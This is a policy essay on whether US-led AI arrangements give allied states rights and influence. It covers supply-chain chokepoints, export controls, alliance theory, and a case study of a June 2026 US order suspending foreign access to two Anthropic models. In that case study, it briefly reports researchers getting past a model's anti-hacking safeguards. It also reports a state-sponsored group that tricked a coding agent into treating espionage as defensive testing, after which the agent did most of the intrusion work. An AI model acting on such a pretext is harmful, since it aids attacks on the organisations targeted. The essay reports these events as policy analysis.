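# Equality among allies in AI policy: can frameworks led by the United States give other countries rights and influence?

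## Who controls frontier AI and what allies depend on

Most allies of the United States get their most advanced artificial intelligence from American companies, under American law. Since January 2025 the US government has presented these countries with several arrangements, including export rules for chips and supply chain agreements, and writers outside government have proposed coalitions of democracies. The debate over equality among allies is about whether such arrangements give the other countries rights and influence over the technology or leave them dependent on decisions in Washington.

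A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, give Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, SpaceXAI's Grok and Google's Gemini as examples. They call the countries that host the developers "producer states", which in practice means the United States and China. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), but the United States and China largely control the infrastructure behind it.

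Allies are states with a defence treaty or a close security partnership with the United States, such as Germany, Japan and South Korea. Many are also middle powers, meaning states with real economic, industrial or regulatory weight but no frontier developer of their own. The threshold for "frontier" is a matter of convention. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the one in a Californian law, 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada train and release general-purpose models, but both fall below that threshold on estimated computing power. Not every middle power is an ally. Nigeria, which is in the same sample because of its rule-making, has no defence treaty with the United States.

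### The supply chain

Training and running a frontier model takes compute, the processing power that comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. These chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand for them still exceeds supply, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI.

American companies design nearly all AI chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and that Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. Two American firms, Cadence and Synopsys, also hold a strong position in the specialised software used to design chips. An archived semiconductor guide from the think tank MacroPolo lists their tools among the industry's chokepoints, which are stages with so few suppliers that one of them can stop everyone else by withholding its product.

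Factories make chips by printing circuits onto silicon wafers with light. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes machines that print with it. Chatham House calls the company's position unmatched. Each machine costs more than $150 million and takes about 18 months to build, by MacroPolo's figures. The wafer also needs a light-sensitive coating called photoresist, and three Japanese firms (JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo) dominate its supply, according to ORF America's *Beyond ASML*.

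The factories are in Taiwan, which is a close security partner of the United States but has no defence treaty with it. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. It also controls nearly all of the advanced packaging that joins a processor and its memory in one unit. The memory has to be unusually fast because the processor sits idle until data arrives. Only three companies make this high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* names finished wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the three main bottlenecks in production.

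The next stage of the supply chain, data centres, is concentrated in the United States, which hosts 5,427 of them, more than ten times as many as any other country, by Stanford HAI's count. Five American companies, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, dominate the building of new ones. Their combined capital spending should exceed $700 billion in 2026, much of it for AI, according to *Middle power AI agency* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank Brookings.

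Developers train models in these data centres by running enormous amounts of text and other data through a program and adjusting billions of internal numbers until its output improves. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so the developer and the owner of the data centre are usually different companies. Users reach the finished model over the internet, either directly from the developer or through a cloud company, which rents out computing and software from its own data centres.

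Allies and partners thus hold much of the middle of the chain, and American firms hold the two ends, but this map does not show what each government controls. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the chain far more finely, into 137 elements in 14 layers, and record separately where a supplier has its headquarters and where the work takes place. The two are often in different countries. Swiss companies supply nine elements, but only one of the nine or so activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one element, while Vietnam hosts the work for four. Liu and Turobov stress that neither a supplier's headquarters nor the location of the work is enough to establish that the government is in control.

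### How much the two producers hold

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the most recent estimate of where compute is located, dated October 27, 2026 and based on customs records. It estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is rising, and was 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, according to a Chinese-language news report on the same data, 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The United States has a smaller share of the world's data centres, 45% according to an Allianz Trade study covered in Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*, but that figure doesn't account for what is in them.

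AI compute can be counted by location or by ownership. A data centre that Microsoft runs in Frankfurt is German by location and American by ownership. Epoch AI estimates that the five big American companies owned 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The share for all American owners must be higher, because those five do not include SpaceX, which has the world's largest AI data centre.

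China's share is harder to pin down:

- Chinese companies owned just over 5% of compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, but that estimate leaves out chips smuggled past American controls. Epoch's median estimate of the smuggled chips, for the years through 2025, would make them roughly a third of all the compute China has.
- An older figure, from May 2025, gave China 15% of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and the United States about three-quarters, in Epoch AI's data. The dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of global capacity, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) acknowledges. The Federal Reserve (2026), whose staff worked with Epoch data as well, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds.

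Estimates of China's share from 5% to 15% are defensible, depending on what one counts and when. The American share matters more for an ally, and it stays above 70% on all these measures. No third country comes close. Germany, Japan and France, which used to rank high in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares of the AI clusters in May 2025.

Leading models are even more concentrated. The United States and China account for all fifty of the top-ranked models and about 90% of the compute for developing and running frontier systems. Woodward and Rogoyski take both figures from an index published in April 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. A few other countries appear on Epoch's list of "notable" models, which uses a looser standard. South Korea's official tally, cited by Brookings, counts 59 such models from the United States in 2025, 35 from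 China and eight from South Korea. Eight is impressive for a country with South Korea's resources, but Brookings does not rate the Korean models on a par with the best American and Chinese ones.

An ally that distrusts American suppliers could hardly turn to Chinese ones for chips. Epoch expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and China wants those chips for itself. Chinese models are easier to get, because Chinese companies give many of them away.

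### Export controls, licences and open weights

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before a listed item, or in some cases access to it, goes to foreign persons. In the United States, the Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the controls on commercial technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and related regulations. The department can refuse a licence or attach conditions to it, and it can change its decision later.

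Under foreign direct product rules, the department also claims authority over some chipmaking equipment that companies build abroad with American technology. A machine made in an allied country can therefore need Washington's permission as well as that of its own government. This is another reason why having a chokepoint firm at home does not give an ally control of the chokepoint.

Between 2022 and 2026, the United States extended its export controls from chips to AI models. In October 2022 it tightened its rules on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. A January 2025 rule added controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models and sorted countries into tiers for chip purchases, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May. In June 2026 the US government required licences for foreign access to two running models, both made by Anthropic.

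A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models on servers they own or rent, so customers send in questions and get back answers but never get a copy of the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's continuing consent. Prominent examples are Chinese, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1.

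Open weights are the obvious safeguard for a country that fears losing access, because no government can switch off a copy that is already on someone else's machine. But the country still needs hardware to run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights), so even at one byte each, it needs 2.8 terabytes of fast memory just to load. That requires a rack of expensive chips, most likely American ones. A downloaded copy also stays the same while newer models improve, and, as Woodward and Rogoyski warn, Beijing could restrict the next generation.

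### One hospital's dependence

Imagine a hospital in Germany whose doctors use an American model to summarise patient records. The hospital buys the service from an American cloud company. When a doctor asks for a summary, the hospital's software sends the record to a data centre, perhaps in Frankfurt, where the model runs; the summary comes back in seconds. The hospital owns neither the chips nor the weights. Its service could stop at any of these points:

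1. The cloud company can suspend the account or drop the model from its catalogue. The American government has some influence here too. Brookings lists tighter end-use requirements in cloud contracts among the ways in which Washington might respond if middle powers organised on their own.
2. The developer can withdraw the model, or the Department of Commerce can leave it little choice. When that happened in June 2026, business customers on the major cloud platforms lost the models at the same moment as everyone else, because the legal duty fell on the model's supplier and not on the platform or its customers.
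3. German or European authorities can forbid the use, under data protection law for example, and Germany can refuse the data centre a permit or a grid connection.
4. Nvidia can stop selling chips to the data centre's owner, or Washington can refuse the licence for them. A halt at TSMC or ASML would have the same effect, though on American customers as well.

A cut-off at the second point takes effect the same day, while one at the fourth takes months or years to do harm. Chips already installed keep running, but capacity stops growing and broken parts go unreplaced. At the third point, Germany can end the service on its own territory, but it has no comparable means of making a foreign developer provide one.

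American jurisdiction covers data as well as supply. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), at Cambridge, cites the US CLOUD Act, a law on access to data that cloud companies hold, as a way for the US government to get access to datasets outside its territory. Storing the patient records in Frankfurt does not by itself put them beyond American law.

Commercial interest protects the hospital to some extent. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue from foreign customers, and Woodward and Rogoyski accept that this makes withdrawal unattractive to the companies. But they add that the June order overrode that interest.

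The hospital could instead run an open-weight model on German-owned servers, which would remove the first two points from the list and leave the fourth. Japan is in that position on a national scale. Noetra, a government-selected project developing Japanese models for robots and industry, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Brookings concludes that Noetra will remain exposed to American jurisdiction for as long as it needs those chips. Hardly anyone in the field thinks a country can escape such ties altogether. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) calls dependence on American and Chinese technology unavoidable and advises middle powers to seek more control over how they deploy it.

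A customer with a grievance can claim under the contract or switch suppliers. Neither option helps the hospital much if the supplier's own government has ordered it to withdraw the service, because contracts usually provide no remedy for that and the other leading suppliers answer either to the same government or to China's. Germany is a treaty ally of the United States, but the German state buys from the same companies on much the same terms and is not obviously better placed than the hospital.

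## What equality, agency and dependence mean between allies

Equality can mean at least four things in AI policy, and a state can have one without the others. Germany, for example, is the legal equal of the United States, even though it may be an ordinary customer for American AI.

### Four senses of equality

Equal legal status is the most widely held kind of equality. Article 2(1) of the UN Charter bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members", so Tuvalu and the United States have the same standing to sign treaties. That standing does not entitle a country to anyone else's technology. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme from the political scientist Stephen Krasner that separates legal recognition from three kinds of control: over what crosses the border, over what happens inside it, and over whether outsiders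 have authority there. A country can have full recognition and be weak on all three.

Equal treatment means that one rule applies to every country in the same way. The January 2025 chip rule openly departed from this by sorting countries into tiers. The June 2026 order came much closer because its licence requirement covered allies and rivals alike, but few allied governments would call that progress. Allies presumably want better treatment than China gets, which is reasonable but is a privilege rather than equal treatment.

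Equal access means that allies can use the same AI systems at the same time and for the same price. German and American hospitals have equal access, for example, if they can buy the same model on the same day and on the same terms. This is the easiest of the four to observe, but a country that has equal access now may not keep it.

Equal say means that an ally's preference counts for as much as the stronger state's when the two decide something together. States can be legally equal without having equal say. The UN Charter, for example, treats all members as sovereign equals but gives five of them a veto in the Security Council.

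Agency is different from all of these. It is a state's ability to make and carry out its own choices about AI, including choices its stronger ally dislikes. A state with an equal say can still be outvoted and have to accept the result. Having its own chips, engineers and money can give a state agency even if it has no say anywhere.

A state depends on a supplier to the extent that losing the supply would hurt and replacing it would be slow or expensive. Trade involves some dependence. Kucik and Botting (2026) argue in *The Architecture of Trust*, an essay on AI cooperation among democracies, that interdependence becomes dependency when switching costs become prohibitive, because the provider then has leverage over the user.

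### What weaker allies trade away

Scholars have studied dependence between allies for longer in military alliances than in AI policy. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, described two fears that allies have. They fear abandonment, in which an ally fails to honour its obligation, and entrapment, in which they are dragged into a conflict over interests they do not share, or share only in part. Moving closer to an ally to avoid abandonment raises the risk of entrapment, while keeping a distance lowers that risk but makes abandonment more likely.

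Both fears also apply to technology. For an ally that uses American AI, abandonment would mean losing models or chips, and entrapment would mean having to join American restrictions on China that hurt its own exporters. The analogy is limited because leaving an ally undefended would probably end the alliance, whereas a government can cut an ally off from a model and keep its troops where they are. The stronger side therefore has much less to lose from technological abandonment, which makes it more likely.

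Most of the evidence on entrapment concerns the stronger state's fear of it. According to RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, scholars have found no case in which the United States fought for a partner that had become aggressive because of an American commitment. There is more evidence of a looser effect in Korea, Vietnam and Libya, where the United States became involved partly out of concern for its reputation or because it treated allies' interests as its own. The weaker ally can also be drawn in, as Japan was in the 2000s when it sent forces to the Indian Ocean and Iraq, for logistics and reconstruction, in support of a US-led campaign.

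How much an ally can resist depends on how much each side needs the other, and for what. Snyder distinguishes direct dependence, where a state needs an ally's help to defend itself, from indirect dependence, where it has a strategic interest in keeping an adversary from controlling the ally. NATO's European members depended heavily and directly on the United States, which depended on them only indirectly, because it wanted to contain Soviet power. Before 1914, France had to increase its own commitment to tighten its alliance with Russia, but it could extract a firmer commitment from Britain. Snyder attributes this difference to the balance of dependence, which favoured Russia over France and France over Britain.

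In a footnote, Snyder writes that a weak, ambiguous commitment gives a state more bargaining power over its ally, but a firm one deters an enemy better. If the same holds for AI, Washington has an ongoing reason to keep the terms of allies' access vague.

In 1991, the political scientist James Morrow proposed that in many alliances a minor power gives up autonomy in exchange for security from a major one. He defines autonomy as "the freedom to pursue desired changes in the status quo". The minor power can give it up by providing military bases or by letting the major power influence its policies. Morrow tested the idea on 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965. He expected such unequal alliances to last longer than equal ones because the weaker side's contribution doesn't depend on its military strength, so changes in that strength don't upset the bargain.

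Japan fits the trade-off only in part. Miyaoka points out in *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model* that Japan has increasingly provided for its own security. Its military spending has risen since the 1960s, except in the 2000s, and new defence guidelines in 1978, 1997 and 2015 expanded its role alongside American forces. Yet the area of the American bases hardly changed between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s, and Japan's payments connected with those forces mostly went up, even though one might expect a stronger Japan to have taken back some autonomy.

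This is only one country, and the bases are an imperfect measure of concessions because Tokyo also values them as a tripwire that would bring the United States into a war. The model therefore counts some things Japan wants as concessions. Even so, the case suggests that governments should not expect a larger contribution to earn them a larger say automatically.

David Lake, another political scientist, goes further than Morrow and calls such relationships hierarchies. His *Regional hierarchy* (2009) treats authority between states as an exchange in which the dominant state supplies order and the citizens of the subordinate state accept its authority as legitimate. The subordinate state also benefits financially. Lake's *Escape from the State of Nature* (2007) found that states in hierarchical relationships spend significantly less on defence, relative to GDP, than states outside them.

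Consent is hard to tell from a lack of alternatives. In a book on the same theme, Lake measures American-led hierarchy by the presence of US bases, exchange-rate links and dependence on trade. All three could look the same whether a country had welcomed the arrangement or had no alternative. An ally's share of American chips or cloud services would be a flawed measure of consent for the same reason.

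### Domination and chokepoints

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a way to draw the distinction that Lake's measures miss. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, he holds that someone is unfree in a choice whenever another party has the power to interfere in it without that person's permission or control. He calls this domination, and it exists even if nobody uses the power. A benevolent colonial government may look after its subjects very well, but they depend on its good will, which nothing forces it to maintain.

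Domination is greatest where one party could interfere with another easily and without penalty, and it shrinks as interference brings penalties or meets resistance. For relations between states, Pettit proposes a "straight-talk test", which requires that representatives of different countries be able to deal with one another plainly, with nobody forced into "the mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant". Constraints that a state accepts for itself, such as those in a treaty, do not count against its freedom in the way imposed ones do.

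A defender of American policy could object that declining to sell is not interference. The United States never promised its allies frontier models, and a shopkeeper who turns away a customer does not ordinarily dominate anyone. Pettit's examples partly answer this objection, since they include an international agency that threatens to withhold important assistance unless a state adopts a policy the agency favours. On this view, merely lacking a model would not amount to domination. But a country whose ministries depend on one, and whose government drops a tax on American technology firms for fear of losing it, is in the position Pettit has in mind.

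For Pettit, the domination of a state is bad because it harms the state's citizens, not because dominating a corporate body is bad in itself. If an outside power can decide what their government may do, citizens do not fully control that government, however fair their elections are.

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman trace this kind of power to the structure of global networks. Networks for payments and data grow around a few hubs, because connecting is more useful where others are already connected. A state with legal authority over a hub, and agencies able to use that authority, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). The hub can be in another country. SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international payments, is a Belgian company. In November 2018 it suspended a number of Iranian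 banks under the threat of American sanctions, although the European Union wanted them to stay connected.

Woodward and Rogoyski apply similar reasoning to frontier models. They call access a privilege that the producing state grants and can withdraw in days "without regard to alliances".

In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) is more hopeful about states between rival powers. Tran studies South Korea, a treaty ally of the United States, and Singapore and India, which are not. All three can delay commitments, align with one side on only some issues, or mediate between rival regulatory systems. Because outsiders can't easily see how AI models work, governments have to rely on audits and certificates, which a country trusted by both sides can supply. Supplying them gives that country real influence over rules, but like any other country, it can still lose access to the models.

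### Six rights an ally may hold

A benefit is a right rather than a favour if an ally would keep it after a quarrel. Six rights are relevant to AI, and each has a weaker version that is easy to mistake for it.

| Right | An ally holds it if | An ally lacks it if |
|---|---|---|
| Information | the stronger state must tell it about a planned restriction early enough for it to prepare | it hears of the restriction from the supplier or the press |
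| Consultation | it can object while the decision is still open, and gets a reasoned answer | officials brief it on a finished decision |
| Assured access | the stronger government has bound itself to allow the supply of named models or compute for a set period, with listed exceptions | only the company has made a promise |
| A vote or veto | its vote counts towards decisions on supply, or its refusal stops them | it votes only on declarations and work programmes |
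| A remedy for breach | someone other than the stronger state can find a breach and order compensation, renewed supply or the right to retaliate | it can only protest |
| A workable exit | it can leave at a cost it can bear, with time to move its data and replace the service | it may leave on paper, but has no substitute |

Any government that promises an ally assured access will want an exception for national security. If it alone decides when the exception applies, the ally is back to revocable access, which another government can lawfully end at its own discretion. A remedy raises the same problem, since someone has to judge whether the stronger state had good reason to break its promise. Even the duty to defend an ally under armed attack can raise that question. In *High, Dry and Allied*, Rubin asks when a state may justifiably breach this duty, rejects both extreme answers and settles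 on a moderate one.

It is hard to judge from an agreement's text whether a country could actually exit. Kucik and Botting want exit rights to be "real rather than theoretical", and they look for that in technical standards as much as in contracts. If systems from different suppliers work together, a country can change vendors, audit what it uses and challenge a practice without losing access to the wider network.

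The rights also differ greatly in how much they burden the stronger state. Sharing information is a light burden, apart from the risk of leaks. A veto is a heavy one and could do harm, because if twenty allies each had one, any of them could block the withdrawal of a model that had turned out to be dangerous.

### Three invented states

Norland's companies and ministries get every American model on the day of release, at American prices, but no treaty covers this access, and Washington could end it tomorrow. Norland has equal legal status and equal access but none of the six rights. It can do a great deal with AI, but it has agency only over choices that its ally does not mind. In Pettit's terms, the United States dominates Norland, even if the two governments get on well for fifty years.

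Norland's finance minister might fairly reply that a cut-off is very unlikely and the models are very good. Pettit's definition doesn't take into account how probable interference is, but a government deciding how much to spend on a backup has to. Norland can be completely exposed to another state's will even if its expected loss is small.

Marenia sits on a joint board with the United States and can veto any new restriction on AI exports to members. But it is poor, its electricity supply is unreliable, it has few chips, and developers don't offer their best models there. The veto cannot get a data centre built or make a company enter a small market. Marenia therefore has an equal say but very little to use it on, and it cannot carry out many of the choices it makes about AI. It might do well to trade its veto for chips, and in an ordinary year most governments would probably prefer Norland's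 position to Marenia's.

Corvia chose to depend on the United States. Its parliament ratified a treaty after a public debate. The United States guarantees Corvia access to models and compute, an arbitrator settles disputes, and either side can leave with two years' notice. In return, Corvia follows American export rules and gives up plans to build its own model. This is hierarchy by consent in Lake's sense. Pettit's theory also gives little ground for complaint, because Corvia accepted the constraints and can end them. Corvia is therefore freer than Norland, even though it depends more on its ally.

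But suppose ten years pass. Corvia's best engineers have moved abroad, its hospitals have built their records around one American system, and another supplier would need at least six years to take over. The treaty still allows Corvia to leave on two years' notice, but doing so would now close hospitals. Corvia still has the guarantee and the arbitrator, and no one has broken or amended the treaty, yet its position has moved closer to Norland's. A government in Corvia's place would have to keep testing whether it could leave, which means paying for an alternative it hopes never to use.

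### Can rules bind the stronger side?

Corvia's guarantee is worth something only if the United States would honour it even when doing so was inconvenient. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) makes the best-known argument that a dominant state might do so. A state that comes out of a major war far stronger than the rest knows that its lead will shrink. If it uses its power freely, weaker states will resist or combine against it, and it will have to keep coercing them. It can instead accept limits on its own conduct, through institutions in which the others have a voice, and get their willing cooperation in return. Ikenberry reads the American-led order after 1945 as a bargain of this kind. The limits make the leader's power less frightening, and the institutions may preserve its favoured arrangements after its lead has gone.

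On this view, unequal power makes rules more valuable to the weaker side, because a strong state can protect its interests without them while a weak one has fewer other ways to do so. Pettit's standard does not require equal strength either. A small shopkeeper can look a rich customer in the eye because the law deters the customer from abusing their wealth.

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power, answer that the comparison fails here because states, unlike the shopkeeper, have nothing like courts and police above them. John Mearsheimer argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions reflect the balance of power and have little effect of their own. In this view, strong states write rules to suit themselves and stop following them when the rules no longer suit them. For example, in August 1971 President Nixon ended the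 convertibility of dollars into gold without consulting the allies who had relied on it. Convertibility had been a central promise of the monetary system that the United States had designed.

The realists seem right that no agreement will hold the United States to a supply promise when it believes its security is at stake. But most disputes are about smaller things, such as commercial advantage, an official's irritation or a badly drafted order. In those disputes, a duty to give notice or an arbitrator who can award compensation could change the outcome by making interference slower and more expensive, so these rights reduce domination but don't end it.

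Whether an ally can get rights depends on bargaining. Ikenberry argues that a leading state gains by binding itself, while Snyder argues that it keeps its leverage by staying vague about its commitments. Washington is therefore most likely to offer firm terms where it is indirectly dependent on a country, because it badly wants to keep that country's factories, minerals or market out of China's reach. Even then, the ally will probably have to name the rights it wants in exchange. Japan, for example, increased its contributions for decades, but the American bases there stayed where they were.

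## Access that can be withdrawn: the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to cut off access to an AI model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this step as the first of its kind. The order covered two Anthropic models, made no exception for allies and kept one model offline for 18 days. It is the most direct evidence of how Washington treats allied users when it sees a security risk in a model they use, but it is a single case, and much of the public information about it comes from Anthropic.

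### Early access through Project Glasswing

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Through this programme, called Project Glasswing, the company wanted maintainers of important software to repair it before attackers had equally capable tools. The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

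On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Its announcement does not name the countries, but the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among them. All except India are treaty allies of the United States. NATO and Samsung also joined, according to a Financial Times story cited by 9to5Mac (2026). The European Union had to negotiate for weeks before Anthropic offered it access in early June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

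These institutions all got their access from a company, Anthropic. It consulted the US government about the expansion but set the security requirements itself, and there is no sign that the government promised the new partners anything.

### The executive order of June 2

President Trump signed an executive order on AI the same day. The text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for releasing the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and could choose those partners with officials. An earlier draft reportedly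 set the period at 90 days, and Chatham House attributes the cut to lobbying.

The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence for releasing a model. It does not mention allies. Its examples of organisations that should get help with access are all domestic: federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of infrastructure such as rural hospitals and community banks. The State Department is not among the agencies named to design the framework. An allied ministry could presumably become a trusted partner, but the order does not assign anyone to consider this.

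### The letter of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. The two share one underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test those safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had also approved the release.

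Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026). A foreign person is an organisation incorporated abroad or anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The requirement therefore covered a ministry in Berlin, a German student in Boston and a German engineer on Anthropic's staff. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations.

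The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

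The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way of getting past some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking.

### A partial return, and limits on OpenAI

Lutnick relaxed the order in a second letter on June 26. Anthropic could now supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick reserving the right to change the list "at any time". Every organisation on the list was American, so the French government's cybersecurity staff still could not use Mythos 5, even though a French engineer at a listed company could.

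On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how access came back:

| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | General release | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | Listed American organisations |
| July 1 | General release | Listed American organisations, with talks continuing about other domestic and international partners |

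On July 2, Chatham House could say only that the EU would "presumably" regain its access to Mythos.

As part of the settlement, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also committed to giving the US government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious failures, advance copies of its threat reports, and computing power for government testing. These commitments include nothing for allied governments. Britain had tested Fable before its launch, but British users still received no exemption on June 12 and were not included on the June 26 list.

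OpenAI also limited access to new models, but without a licence order. On June 26 it announced that its GPT-5.6 models would go first to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that officials had asked for the limit. OpenAI called it a short-term step and expected a broader release within weeks. For an ally's hospital or cyber agency, a request to the supplier has the same immediate effect as an order, but it is harder to contest because there is no government decision to challenge in court.

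### The legal basis

Lutnick's first letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for some transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, but never one this broad.

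The law firm Mayer Brown sets out the two legal grounds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used this power before.
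- An existing regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

The second ground supports a ban on supplying China better than one on supplying Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it finds no precedent for responding with a licence requirement for every foreigner. The department might reply that blocking only Chinese users would achieve little, because a Chinese agency can easily open an account through a company in a third country. That is a reasonable argument for checking customers more carefully, but a weaker one for refusing a NATO government whose identity nobody doubts.

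A more basic question is whether using a model remotely counts as an export. A doctor in Germany who uses Fable 5 gets text back, not the model's weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions since, and they were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In January, the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give the Commerce Department power over remote access. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both read the bill as a sign that legislators thought the department lacked that power.

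The department's best reply probably concerns distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. If a rival can copy a model's abilities by asking it enough questions, then access gives away some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects this reply by analogy. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the form a computer runs, does not count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. The analogy helps with the legal question but may understate the practical problem. Recovering source code is slow and inefficient, whereas Anthropic itself has repeatedly warned that Chinese laboratories extract abilities from its models through systematic questioning.

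Rozenshtein suggests another legal theory. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might meet that definition, while a summary of a patient's records would not. On this theory, the department could justify a ban on all foreign use only by showing that Anthropic's filters let too many dangerous answers through, which the two sides disagreed about. Rozenshtein still considers the legal framework "facially plausible", a much more favorable view than the one in the Harvard essay.

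A court may never decide whether the order was lawful. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have it struck down, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's statutory powers. A week later Lutnick withdrew the controls, which gave Legion most of what it was asking for.

The answer matters to allies, although a win for Legion would not give them much. If remote use is an export, the department can require a licence for almost any American AI service that foreigners use. If it is not, allied users are safe from this particular control until Congress passes the bill. Either way, their access would not be protected by any promise the United States has made to an ally.

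### The government's reasons

David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public defence of the order. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get past Fable's guardrails, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said the flaw could make a cyber weapon operable, and he described the export control as a last resort. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* likewise cites an official who said the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release.

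Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. In September 2025, the company caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the group tricked the agent into believing it was doing defensive testing, and that the agent carried out an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, but a government that knew of the campaign had good reason to take a report of weak safeguards seriously.

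Anthropic disputes how serious the reported flaw was. It says the technique produced only routine defensive work and that several weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the order denied Fable to allied users without keeping that ability from Beijing. Anthropic also says the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. But the company had an interest in playing the flaw down, and the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot determine how serious the flaw was.

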